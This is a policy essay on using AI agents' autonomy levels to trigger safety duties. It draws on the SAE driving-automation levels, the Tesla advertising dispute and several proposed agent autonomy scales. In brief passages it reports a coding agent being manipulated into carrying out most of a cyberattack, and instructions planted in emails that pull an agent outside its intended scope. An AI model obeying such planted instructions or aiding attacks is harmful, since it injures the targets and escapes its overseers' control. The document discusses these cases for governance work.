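# Autonomy levels for AI agents as triggers for precaution

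## What an autonomy trigger is and why anyone wants one

An autonomy trigger is a rule that requires a specific precaution once an AI agent reaches a stated level of autonomy. An AI agent is an AI model with software tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Its autonomy is how far it acts without involving the person or system it works for. For example, a company might be free to run a purchasing agent as long as an employee approves each payment, but have to get an outside safety test before letting the agent pay suppliers on its own.

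Interest in such rules has grown as agents have advanced. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, the field lacks standard safety practices, and incidents are increasing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue for grading agents rather than regulating them all alike, because a single standard for very different agents will either burden the simple ones needlessly or leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of the others.

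### Autonomy is not capability

Capability is what an agent is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it to. People often confuse it with autonomy, and two examples from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) show the difference. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs all day in the background of an application and does large volumes of sums unsupervised, has high autonomy and very little capability. An agent that performs well on standard tests and has many tools is highly capable, but its autonomy is low if its developer makes it consult its user before every action.

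Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can hold the model, the tools and the setting fixed and still choose how often the agent must turn to its user. (They call what an agent's tools make possible its "agency", which is part of capability under the definition above.) They grant that capability influences autonomy. An agent that keeps getting stuck will need help however its developer configures it.

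Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. This small change in wording makes a large practical difference, because a developer can declare a design decision, but testers might have to find out whether a system has a capacity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the field has no standard way to measure this one.

Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent that asks another program for permission at every step has low autonomy on their definition, even if no person is involved. Anyone who wants autonomy levels to track human oversight has to account for this separately.

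### Safeguards before proof

The word "precaution" has a history in environmental and health law. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes a precaution-based approach as taking measures without waiting for all the necessary scientific knowledge. It quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

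The precautionary principle is narrower than "better safe than sorry". It applies only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has left the size of the risk uncertain. *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's plain-language summary for the EU, says that it "can never justify arbitrary decisions". Measures must be proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen. A total ban may be excessive for some risks but the only possible response to others. Authorities should revise the measures as knowledge improves. They may also shift the burden of proof, for example by keeping a medicine off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe, but the European Commission declines to make that a general rule.

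The Commission had the environment and human, animal and plant health in mind, so applying the principle to AI agents extends it beyond its intended use. The same reasoning has still reached AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence for a policy, along with harms already observed. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) likewise want researchers to anticipate harms from agents and not merely react to them. A trigger makes precaution proportionate by requiring little at the bottom of a scale and more at each level above.

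### The five parts of a trigger

Any trigger needs a variable, a scale, a way to assign a level, a threshold and a duty. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has all five. Organisations can use it to sort their own agents into low, medium and high risk, with the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues as one input.

| Part | What it settles | How ARC fills it |
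|---|---|---|
| Variable | Which property of the agent matters | Autonomy, together with scores on twelve risk dimensions |
| Scale | The steps that divide the property | Five levels, from an agent that acts on command to one that its user can only monitor |
| Assignment | Who gives the agent its level, and on what evidence | The person filling in the assessment picks the level |
| Threshold | Where a duty begins | Levels 3 and 4 lift a borderline agent to medium risk; level 5 alone means high risk |
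| Duty | What someone must then do | Documentation and audit logs at low risk, a kill switch and closer monitoring at medium, third-party validation at high |

ARC's controls are recommendations. ARC becomes a trigger in the strict sense only when a company's management, a customer or a regulator makes them binding.

Proposals often leave parts out. Chan and colleagues suggest that it might be beneficial to agree on a "threshold of agency as a deployment bar", above which a system could not be put to certain uses in sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Their proposal includes a variable and a duty, but not yet a scale or anyone to place a system on it, although they do call for metrics of agency. People can easily agree with such a proposal, but they can't enforce it, because two people applying it to the same agent could reach opposite answers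 and have no way to settle the disagreement.

### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm imposes the duty on an agent that would have done no serious harm without it, and a miss leaves a harmful agent exempt.

The calculator agent is an example of a false alarm. If its user can only watch it, it is at level 5, which under ARC is enough by itself to put it in the high-risk tier. Someone would then have to pay for third-party validation of an agent that adds numbers. The validation would also cause delay, might keep a useful product from shipping, and would take reviewers' attention away from a more dangerous agent.

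An autonomy trigger can also miss a risky agent. For example, one agent might earn money online by itself, while another does the same after stopping once for a simple approval. Feng and colleagues point out that the two carry similar risks, yet a threshold drawn between their levels would catch only the first. (ARC guards against such misses by also putting an agent in the top tier if it scores high on any of ARC's twelve dimensions, but this doesn't help with the calculator.) The harm from a miss often falls on people who never chose to use the agent, and some of it may be impossible to undo.

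A safeguard is worth having when its cost, *C*, is less than *p* × *H*, where *H* is the size of the harm it would prevent and *p* is the probability of that harm without it. If an outside test costs $50,000 and reliably prevents a $10 million failure, it pays for itself once the chance of that failure passes 1 in 200. A level of autonomy is useful to a rule-maker only to the extent that *p* or *H* rises with it. For AI agents, nobody knows *p* with much confidence, and precaution is meant for this kind of uncertainty. Lowering the autonomy threshold means the rule misses fewer dangerous agents but raises more false alarms over safe ones. To reduce both errors, a rule needs a variable that tracks risk more closely or a more accurate way of assigning levels.

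False alarms may be less common than critics of precaution expect. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, took 88 cases from health and environmental policy that various writers had presented as needless regulation and checked each against the scientific literature. Only four proved to be false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf blight, a corn disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks and another third remained scientifically unsettled; in some of the others, regulators had never acted. The harm from the four false alarms was mainly economic, though the swine flu response also led to some deaths.

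Hansen and Tickner take this to show that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The finding is useful against anyone who cites those 88 cases, but it only partly applies to AI agents. They counted a case as a false alarm only where later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent, so their count of false alarms leaves out every unsettled case. They also didn't start from a list of all precautionary regulations, so the overall rate of false alarms is unknown. Finally, the regulators they studied mostly judged one hazard at a time. An autonomy trigger covers a whole class of agents on the basis of a single property, so it is bound to include some harmless ones.

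### The case for autonomy as the variable

Why pick this property over others? The argument rests on four premises, which differ in how much evidence they need.

The most obvious reason is that people check a more autonomous agent less often, which is close to true by definition. At the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The unstated assumption that the missing checks would have caught something is empirical. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the expert assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) as warning that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. But Feng and colleagues mention that users' interventions may add errors when the material is too complex for them to follow.

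User oversight also gives no protection when the user is the threat. Liu and colleagues recount that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into attacking roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out 80 to 90% of the attack autonomously. Any permission prompts would have gone to the attackers, so autonomy mattered instead because it saved them labour.

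Simple errors can also compound over many steps when no user is there to step in, as Feng and colleagues observe. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the task, it completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time and 100 steps only about 37% of the time. A reviewer who caught every mistake at each tenth step would keep any error from affecting more than ten steps. Whether real agents fit this calculation is an empirical question, because it assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices and repairs its own. Chan and colleagues worry about a related problem, harm that accumulates from actions that each look inconsequential. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Checking each action separately might not have helped, because each rent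 could have looked reasonable on its own.

The third premise concerns speed. An agent that must wait for approval can work only as fast as a person reads its requests, while one that doesn't wait could alter thousands of records before anyone opens the log. Few would dispute that unsupervised agents act faster, but it is an open empirical question how often the extra speed makes a reversible mistake irreversible. The answer will differ greatly between drafting documents and moving money.

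The last premise concerns responsibility. Chan and colleagues draw on earlier work about a "responsibility gap", in which the people who design an autonomous system are far removed from the consequences of its use. They insist that humans remain morally responsible however the system behaves. The premise therefore involves both fact and judgement. Good logs would help investigators reconstruct who set an agent going and with what instructions, but who ought to answer for the result is a moral and legal question that can't be settled by measuring the agent.

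The premises make it plausible that more autonomy means more risk, other things being equal, but they do not establish how much more. Liu and colleagues overstate the earlier work when they cite Chan and colleagues as having shown that the likelihood and severity of harm both scale with agency. Chan and colleagues argue for the connection and call for metrics with which others could study it. They also chose agency rather than autonomy as their variable, and they break it into four characteristics: how little the designers specify about the method, how directly the system affects the world, how far it pursues a goal, and how far ahead it plans. They think autonomy corresponds mostly to directness and blurs distinctions worth keeping. They note that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect little beyond the product they are making.

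Despite these objections, autonomy has one practical advantage as a trigger, which is that a developer can reduce it. To stay below a threshold, a company can put a person back into the loop and keep the same model in service, whereas lowering an agent's capability means giving up some of what it can do. The company is unlikely to add human involvement voluntarily, which is a fair reason to make the duty compulsory, because that involvement costs money and, as Chan and colleagues argue, firms that deploy systems that are more agentic than their competitors' would probably earn more.

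### An old kind of scale

People have ranked machines by how much they do without a person for nearly half a century. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Divers were reaching their limits, remote arms were clumsy, and fully autonomous robots did not exist. Supervisory control was the promising middle option, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and steps in or reprograms it when necessary.

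Their ten-level scale describes the possible ways to divide work between a person and a computer. At the first level, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves. At the tenth, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. An agent that stops for a permission prompt would fit the fifth level fairly well.

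Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels described options for engineers and carried no legal duties. Levels of this kind became a basis for regulation in road transport, with the driving-automation scale SAE J3016.

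## How the SAE driving levels are defined, assigned and used in law

SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014. This section uses the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which SAE International developed with the International Organization for Standardization. The standard is voluntary, but regulators in the United States and elsewhere have attached duties to its levels, so it is a useful example of what happens to an autonomy scale once legal consequences depend on it.

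An SAE level applies to a feature of a car, and only while that feature is switched on. The same car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and it is at Level 0 when the driver has turned them all off. SAE International therefore recommends against the phrase "automated vehicle". It also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced systems follow their users' commands and do not govern themselves.

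### Five questions that give a level

The levels depend on how a person and a system divide what J3016 calls the dynamic driving task. That task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating and braking, and of noticing and responding to whatever is on the road. It excludes strategic choices, such as where to go and when to set off.

Tellis, Engelman and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, turned the first edition of the scale into five yes-or-no questions. They wrote for a consortium of six carmakers, with sponsorship from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety. A classifier goes through the questions in order and stops as soon as an answer settles the level:

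1. Does the feature control steering or speed on a sustained basis, in response to what is around the car? If not, it is Level 0. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it steps in only for a moment. Conventional cruise control is too, on this reading, since it holds a speed without reacting to the car ahead.
2. Does it control both steering and speed at once? If not, it is Level 1. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car in front but doesn't steer, stops here.
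3. Does the driver have to supervise it in normal operation? If so, it is Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it can't operate normally? If so, it is Level 3. This is the question of fallback. From Level 4 upwards, the system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights.
5. Is its scope of operation limited? If so, it is Level 4, and otherwise Level 5.

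The limits in the last question make up the feature's operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work. These conditions can include road types, speeds, weather, lighting and particular places. A Level 5 feature has no such limits and must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled person reasonably could.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who provides the fallback | Operational design domain |
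|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE International acknowledges that who does the driving and where the feature works are independent matters, but J3016 combines them on one scale for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have therefore been Level 4 for decades, although a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. A full description of a feature has to include its operational design domain as well as its level.

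SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 and calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and do not rank features by merit or sophistication. This makes the scale awkward to use as a trigger, because "at or above Level 3" assumes an order. The person does have less to do at each higher level, but the level is a much weaker guide to danger. A shuttle moving at walking pace behind barriers is higher on the scale than a car doing 130 km/h with a driver supervising.

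### Why the line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most

Levels 2 and 3 differ in what the person in the driver's seat has to do. At both levels the software steers and controls the speed, so a passer-by could not tell which level a car on the motorway is using. At Level 2, the person is still the driver and must see a stopped lorry and brake if the software fails to notice it. At Level 3, the system has to notice the lorry, and the person is free to stop supervising the system. J3016 calls this person a "fallback-ready user", who takes over when the system issues a request or when something plainly breaks, such as the suspension.

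Levels 2 and 3 also differ in who keeps a feature within its operational design domain, though this difference gets less attention. Features at Levels 3 and 4 monitor their own domain and prevent anyone from using them outside it. Under J3016, features at Levels 1 and 2 need not do this, and the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch them on. A Level 2 feature meant for motorways could therefore work badly on a country lane and still be Level 2.

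NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) adopted the SAE levels and separated Levels 0 to 2, where the person is mainly responsible for monitoring the road, from Levels 3 to 5, where the system is. It called the upper group "highly automated vehicles" and aimed most of its guidance at them. NHTSA asked manufacturers to send it a letter on 15 safety topics, including cybersecurity, crash behaviour and fallback, at least four months before testing a new feature on public roads. The policy was voluntary, and the agency replaced it the next year, but the division between Levels 2 and 3 has lasted.

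Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens if nobody responds when the system asks a person to take over. A Level 4 feature must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. A feature that can do so in most foreseeable conditions but sometimes needs a person is Level 3. People evidently found this hard to apply, since SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between the two levels among the main changes in the 2021 edition.

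### The maker assigns the level

One heading in J3016 begins "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured". SAE International explains that nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. The level expresses the maker's design intent, based on what the maker knows from designing, developing and testing the feature. According to a note to the standard's flow chart, the information needed to answer the chart's questions "cannot be empirically derived".

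No amount of test driving can establish whether a feature is Level 2 or Level 4. Suppose that testers drive a car for 10,000 miles and never have to help it. That would fit a Level 4 feature, but it would also fit a very good Level 2 feature, because J3016 sets minimum capabilities for each level and no maximum. The two levels differ in whether the maker expects somebody to be watching, which the test doesn't measure.

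Design intent also survives a good deal of contrary evidence. SAE International gives three examples:

- A feature designed as Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 just because it meets one road it can't handle.
- A person who falls asleep behind the wheel while a Level 3 feature is on is still the fallback-ready user, although no longer ready for anything.
- A feature designed as Level 4 stays at Level 4 during road tests in which an employee has to supervise it and intervene.

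Tellis and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they classified real products. They applied their questions to Toyota's Automated Highway Driving Assistant, using a published description. The first two were easy to answer because the feature controlled both speed and steering. The description did not cover the third, whether the driver has to supervise, so they cited "Toyota's current view" that supervision was necessary, which made the feature Level 2. Toyota could presumably have changed its view, and with it the level, without changing the software. Tellis and colleagues concluded that a correct classification needs a full description from the manufacturer, and even the test procedure they drafted began with a form for the manufacturer to fill in. Six carmakers had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Toyota example supports it.

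Evidence can still disprove a declared level. If a maker declares Level 4 but an investigator finds that the cars sometimes depend on a remote operator to perform the fallback, the declaration is wrong. J3016 uses this case to show how a supposed Level 4 feature can actually be Level 3. A level declared too low is far harder to expose. A maker can tell drivers to watch the road at all times, and the feature then fits the definition of Level 2 however well it drives. The best evidence against such a maker would be internal plans or engineering documents showing that it was developing a feature for people who don't watch the road. The rule about test vehicles would then apply, and having a supervising driver would be no defence.

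Under NHTSA's 2016 policy, manufacturers were to determine the level of each system according to SAE's definitions. The agency would review the designation and "advise the manufacturer" if it disagreed, but the policy gave it no power to substitute its own level. NHTSA kept its ordinary authority over safety defects, under which it can have vehicles recalled whatever their level.

### Laws that use the levels, and one that doesn't

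SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, but says one of their purposes is to help determine the scope of laws and regulations. Some US states define an "autonomous" vehicle to mean roughly Level 3 and above. California requires a permit to test or deploy vehicles with Level 3 to 5 features on public roads, but not vehicles with only Level 2 features. In China, Volkswagen's local group has obtained a Level 3 test permit in the city of Hefei and begun testing, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026).

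The levels also determine which crashes American companies have to report. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a standing order that covered both Level 2 features and automated driving systems, the J3016 term for Levels 3 to 5. For Level 2, companies had to report a crash if the feature had been on within the previous 30 seconds and the crash was serious, for example if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian. For Levels 3 to 5, they also had to report crashes with only minor damage. NHTSA has since amended the details. The order is a trigger with graded duties, which limits the harm from a low declaration, because a maker that declares Level 2 avoids reporting minor crashes but still has to report serious ones.

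Even so, investigators and the public depend heavily on the maker's data. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data showed that its driver assistance was on, but parts of the data were redacted.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, governs automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-type roads. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The UN body responsible presented it as the first binding international regulation for Level 3 automation. It sets specific requirements for the car rather than relying on the Level 3 label. The car has to check that the driver is available, using signs such as eye closure and head movement. It must therefore detect and respond to a sleeping driver, whom J3016 would still class as the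 fallback-ready user. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. It must normally allow at least ten seconds first, during which a car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does without the SAE levels altogether. It has its own "self-driving test" with two limbs. Somebody must have designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The government decides whether to authorise a vehicle as meeting the test, guided by safety principles that aim at the standard of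 a careful and competent human driver or better. (The Act also shields the person in the driver's seat from many driving offences while an authorised feature is driving, an arrangement that has inspired a liability scheme for AI agents.)

The boundary set by the British test is almost the same as the one between Levels 2 and 3. But the test requires proof of capability as well as the maker's intention, and someone other than the maker decides whether a vehicle passes. This deals with makers who overstate what their vehicles can do, but does less about those who understate it. A company that tells drivers to keep watching the road has no stated intention that its cars will travel autonomously, so it never has to take the test. The Act addresses this problem separately, by making it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in ways likely to mislead people into thinking that it can drive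 itself.

### Tesla's Level 2 declaration

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known example of the gap between a system's declared level and what customers may believe about it. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that it remains a Level 2 system and that the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times. Even if the software does 95% or 100% of the driving, the system stays at Level 2 and the owner is still the driver under J3016, as long as Tesla's design and instructions require supervision.

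A maker that declares its system Level 2 can release it to customers in California without the permit that a Level 3 feature would need. It also faces lighter federal crash reporting requirements. After a crash, it has a strong argument that the driver should have been watching, though that argument can fail. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its more basic driver-assistance system. But a Level 2 maker can't tell buyers that they may read or watch a film on the motorway, which is much of what they would pay for. Makers are therefore tempted to declare Level 2 to the regulator while giving the product a name that suggests a higher level.

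California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that December that the department had adopted the judge's finding. The judge found that the names were misleading and broke state law because cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either at the time of the advertisements or since. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and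 gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would apply.

Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more advanced system. It then avoided a suspension by ending its use of "Autopilot" in its California marketing, as California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February. Tesla is still contesting the finding. In a complaint dated 13 February, its lawyers argued that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The suit appears to be pending still in late 2026.

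In October, in a case separate from the DMV's, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California pursue class actions over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The same month, Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla was moving away from the "self-driving" name in Europe to help win approval there.

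The California DMV found that Tesla's advertising violated the law by implying a higher level than the one Tesla had declared. It did not find that the declared level was wrong, though people often cite the case as proof of that. Its finding that the cars can't operate as autonomous vehicles is consistent with Level 2. The case shows that regulators can usefully compare a maker's marketing with its declared level without having to measure anything, but this only works on makers who advertise carelessly. A company that declared and advertised Level 2 would pass even if it knew that its customers had stopped watching the road.

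### Koopman's criticisms and SAE's answer

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, pointed out that Tesla's own fine print requires a 93-year-old in one of its advertisements to watch the road. The older drivers who most need the system may be the least able to supervise it. J3016 does not account for this problem because it defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, not by whether they can do it.

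Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has pressed this objection for years. His main criticism concerns the driver's readiness at Level 3. The feature may go a long time without needing the driver, who is free to do something else, and then need them within seconds. People are bad at responding this quickly, because someone who has been reading has to look up, work out where the other cars are and decide what to do while moving at speed. J3016 calls for a "timely" request that leaves "sufficient time" to respond, but it doesn't specify a time that would suit a tired driver or a complicated junction. It also relies on the user to notice certain mechanical failures that may not trigger a request.

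Koopman sees a related weakness in Level 2. The better the software drives, the harder it is for a person to stay attentive, and J3016 does not require the car to monitor the driver's attention. A third complaint concerns the use of design intent in law. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have argued that a company can test immature automated driving on public roads, with ordinary customers as the safety drivers, and avoid the rules for automated vehicles by calling the system Level 2. Koopman has proposed replacing the levels, for public and legal purposes, with a few operating modes based on what the person in the car is responsible for.

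SAE International answers such criticism in J3016 itself, which it describes as "a convention based upon reasoned agreement" that imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about how well a system performs. A feature that fails to meet the definition of Level 4 is not necessarily unsafe. On this view, J3016 is not to blame for the dangers of Level 3, because it only defines the level. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, similarly traces the standard's origins to the need for common terminology, but adds that J3016 grew over time to recognise human roles.

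This is a fair defence of the document, but it only partly answers Koopman. A clear vocabulary can still be a poor basis for a legal duty, and SAE International does recommend the levels for defining the scope of laws. Lawmakers can learn from Regulation 157, which takes roughly the Level 3 division of roles and adds the driver checks and time limit that J3016 leaves out. A statute that refers only to "Level 3" assigns the roles without ensuring that anyone can perform them.

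### What carries over to software agents

Much of J3016's logic applies readily to AI agents. One can ask who carries out an agent's actions, who checks them, who deals with failures, and whether the agent works only under limited conditions. J3016 assigns a level to a feature while it is switched on, and this also suits agents. A coding agent would have one level in a permission mode that asks before every command and another in a mode that never asks, much as a car can be at different levels on the motorway and in the car park.

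Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, which makes it hard to verify for the same reason as an SAE level. A tester can see what an agent does but not how closely its developer expects someone to watch it. A developer that wants to avoid a duty can say that users must review everything, whether or not they will, just as Tesla tells drivers they must supervise. Any check on the levels developers declare for their agents has to account for this.

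The analogy is weaker for the task itself. Driving is a single activity, and its components stay the same on every trip. An agent that organises a conference may search for venues, write to speakers, sign a contract and pay a deposit. Its user might approve the payment, skim the contract and never look at the emails. J3016 gives each feature exactly one level, and it is hard to say what that level would be here. J3016 also leaves strategic choices, such as the destination, out of the driving task, while people often use agents to avoid making such choices themselves.

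A car with a Level 2 feature also has one driver, who is easy to identify. An agent may have a user who gave it the task, an employer who set its permissions, a developer who can change the model overnight and a second agent that reviews its output. Each person could reasonably believe that another person or the second agent is monitoring it. Level 5 means being able to drive wherever a typically skilled person could, and licensing gives some idea of what such a person can do. Computer work has no comparable benchmark, because no typical person can do everything on a computer.

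Operational design domains cause even more difficulty. A carmaker can describe one in terms of roads, speeds, weather and daylight, and a car can usually detect that it is about to leave the motorway. A company might limit an agent to "refund requests from customers in English", but an email that looks like a refund request can contain anything, including instructions planted by an attacker. The agent may therefore leave its domain without any sign that it could recognise. Under J3016, a Level 3 feature has to recognise when it leaves its domain so that it can ask for help.

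Software has an advantage over cars because it can often wait. A driver has to take back control of a car at 130 km/h within seconds, whereas an agent that is unsure about an invoice can leave it until Monday. Koopman's worry about sudden handovers is therefore less serious for many office tasks. The advantage disappears when the agent is partway through a task that can't be safely interrupted. A car that has reached the hard shoulder is usually out of the worst danger, but an agent that stops after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database may leave the company with two incomplete copies while orders are still coming in.

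## The main autonomy scales proposed for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have several competing autonomy scales and no agreed definition of an agent, whereas carmakers share one scale, J3016, though they may dispute where a feature belongs on it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a September compendium of definitions and tests, traces the confusion over what an agent is back to the 1970s. It cites a 2026 textbook that describes agents as perceiving their environment, making their own decisions and optimising networks, and a research article from the same year that describes them as completing specific tasks and communicating with one another. Leading companies also differ. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that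 only suggests the next line of code fits neither company's definition, but a prominent scale of agent autonomy includes it at the lowest level.

The confusion affects users as well as researchers. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. J3016 is meant to make this clear for drivers.

The table lists four of the scales. Each row groups levels that share a number, but those levels often mean quite different things.

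| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: how much the system can do alone | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Reavis: what a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Nothing | (none) | Nothing, because the AI can't act |
| 1 | Tool | A single task | Operator | Every action |
| 2 | Consultant | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Collaborator | A plan or batch of actions |
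| 3 | Collaborator | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Consultant | The boundaries within which the AI acts |
| 4 | Expert | All tasks in certain circumstances | Approver | No single actions or narrow boundaries; people watch for problems |
| 5 | Agent | All tasks, without oversight | Observer | Broad strategy at most |

"Consultant" and "collaborator" appear in opposite orders in two of the columns because Morris and colleagues name the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name the role left to the person. Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for their top level, but the other three scales apply to systems that most people would call agents well before that point.

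### Morris and colleagues: from tool to agent

Morris and colleagues published their autonomy scale in 2023 as part of a scheme for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence. The scheme also has a performance scale, which runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everybody. As Lassiter and Bent summarise it, higher levels of autonomy become achievable as performance improves.

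The levels differ in who leads the work. At Level 1, a person fully controls the task and uses the AI for mundane parts of it. At Level 2, the AI does a substantial part of the work, but only when a person asks it to. At Level 3, the person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals and tasks together. At Level 4, the AI leads, while the person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks. At Level 5, the AI works without human involvement.

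Morris and colleagues give an example of a risk at each level: over-reliance at Level 1, targeted manipulation at Level 2, emotional attachment to a digital companion at Level 3 and mass job losses at Level 4. These harms differ in kind and don't get steadily worse. Manipulation of millions of voters (Level 2) might well be more serious than lonely people's attachment to digital companions (Level 3). The examples are useful as a list of risks to watch for, but they give a regulator no reason to set a threshold at one level rather than another.

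### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy as one part of a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels, A.0 to A.5, from J3016. The levels depend on how much of the work a system can do without its "principal", the person or system it acts for. An A.1 system can do one task by itself. An A.3 system does most tasks but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and an A.4 system can do everything alone, but only under certain conditions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider A.5 a desirable goal, because it means the principal has lost control. They make an exception for systems with limited capabilities, robust alignment and no way of affecting the outside world.

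The autonomy scale is meant to be used with three others. Efficacy is how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how intricate an objective the system can pursue, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. Together, the four scores make up the system's "agentic profile".

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
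|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo could only place stones on a virtual board and Claude could operate a computer. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat them identically, which is a good argument for using the other three scores as well.

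AlphaGo's score also shows how much a system's autonomy level depends on what counts as the task. AlphaGo chose every move without help, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at A.3 because people had to start and end the games, deal with technical faults and make sure it followed tournament rules. If the task is only to play Go, A.4 seems at least as good a fit.

### Feng, McDonald and Zhang: the part left to the user

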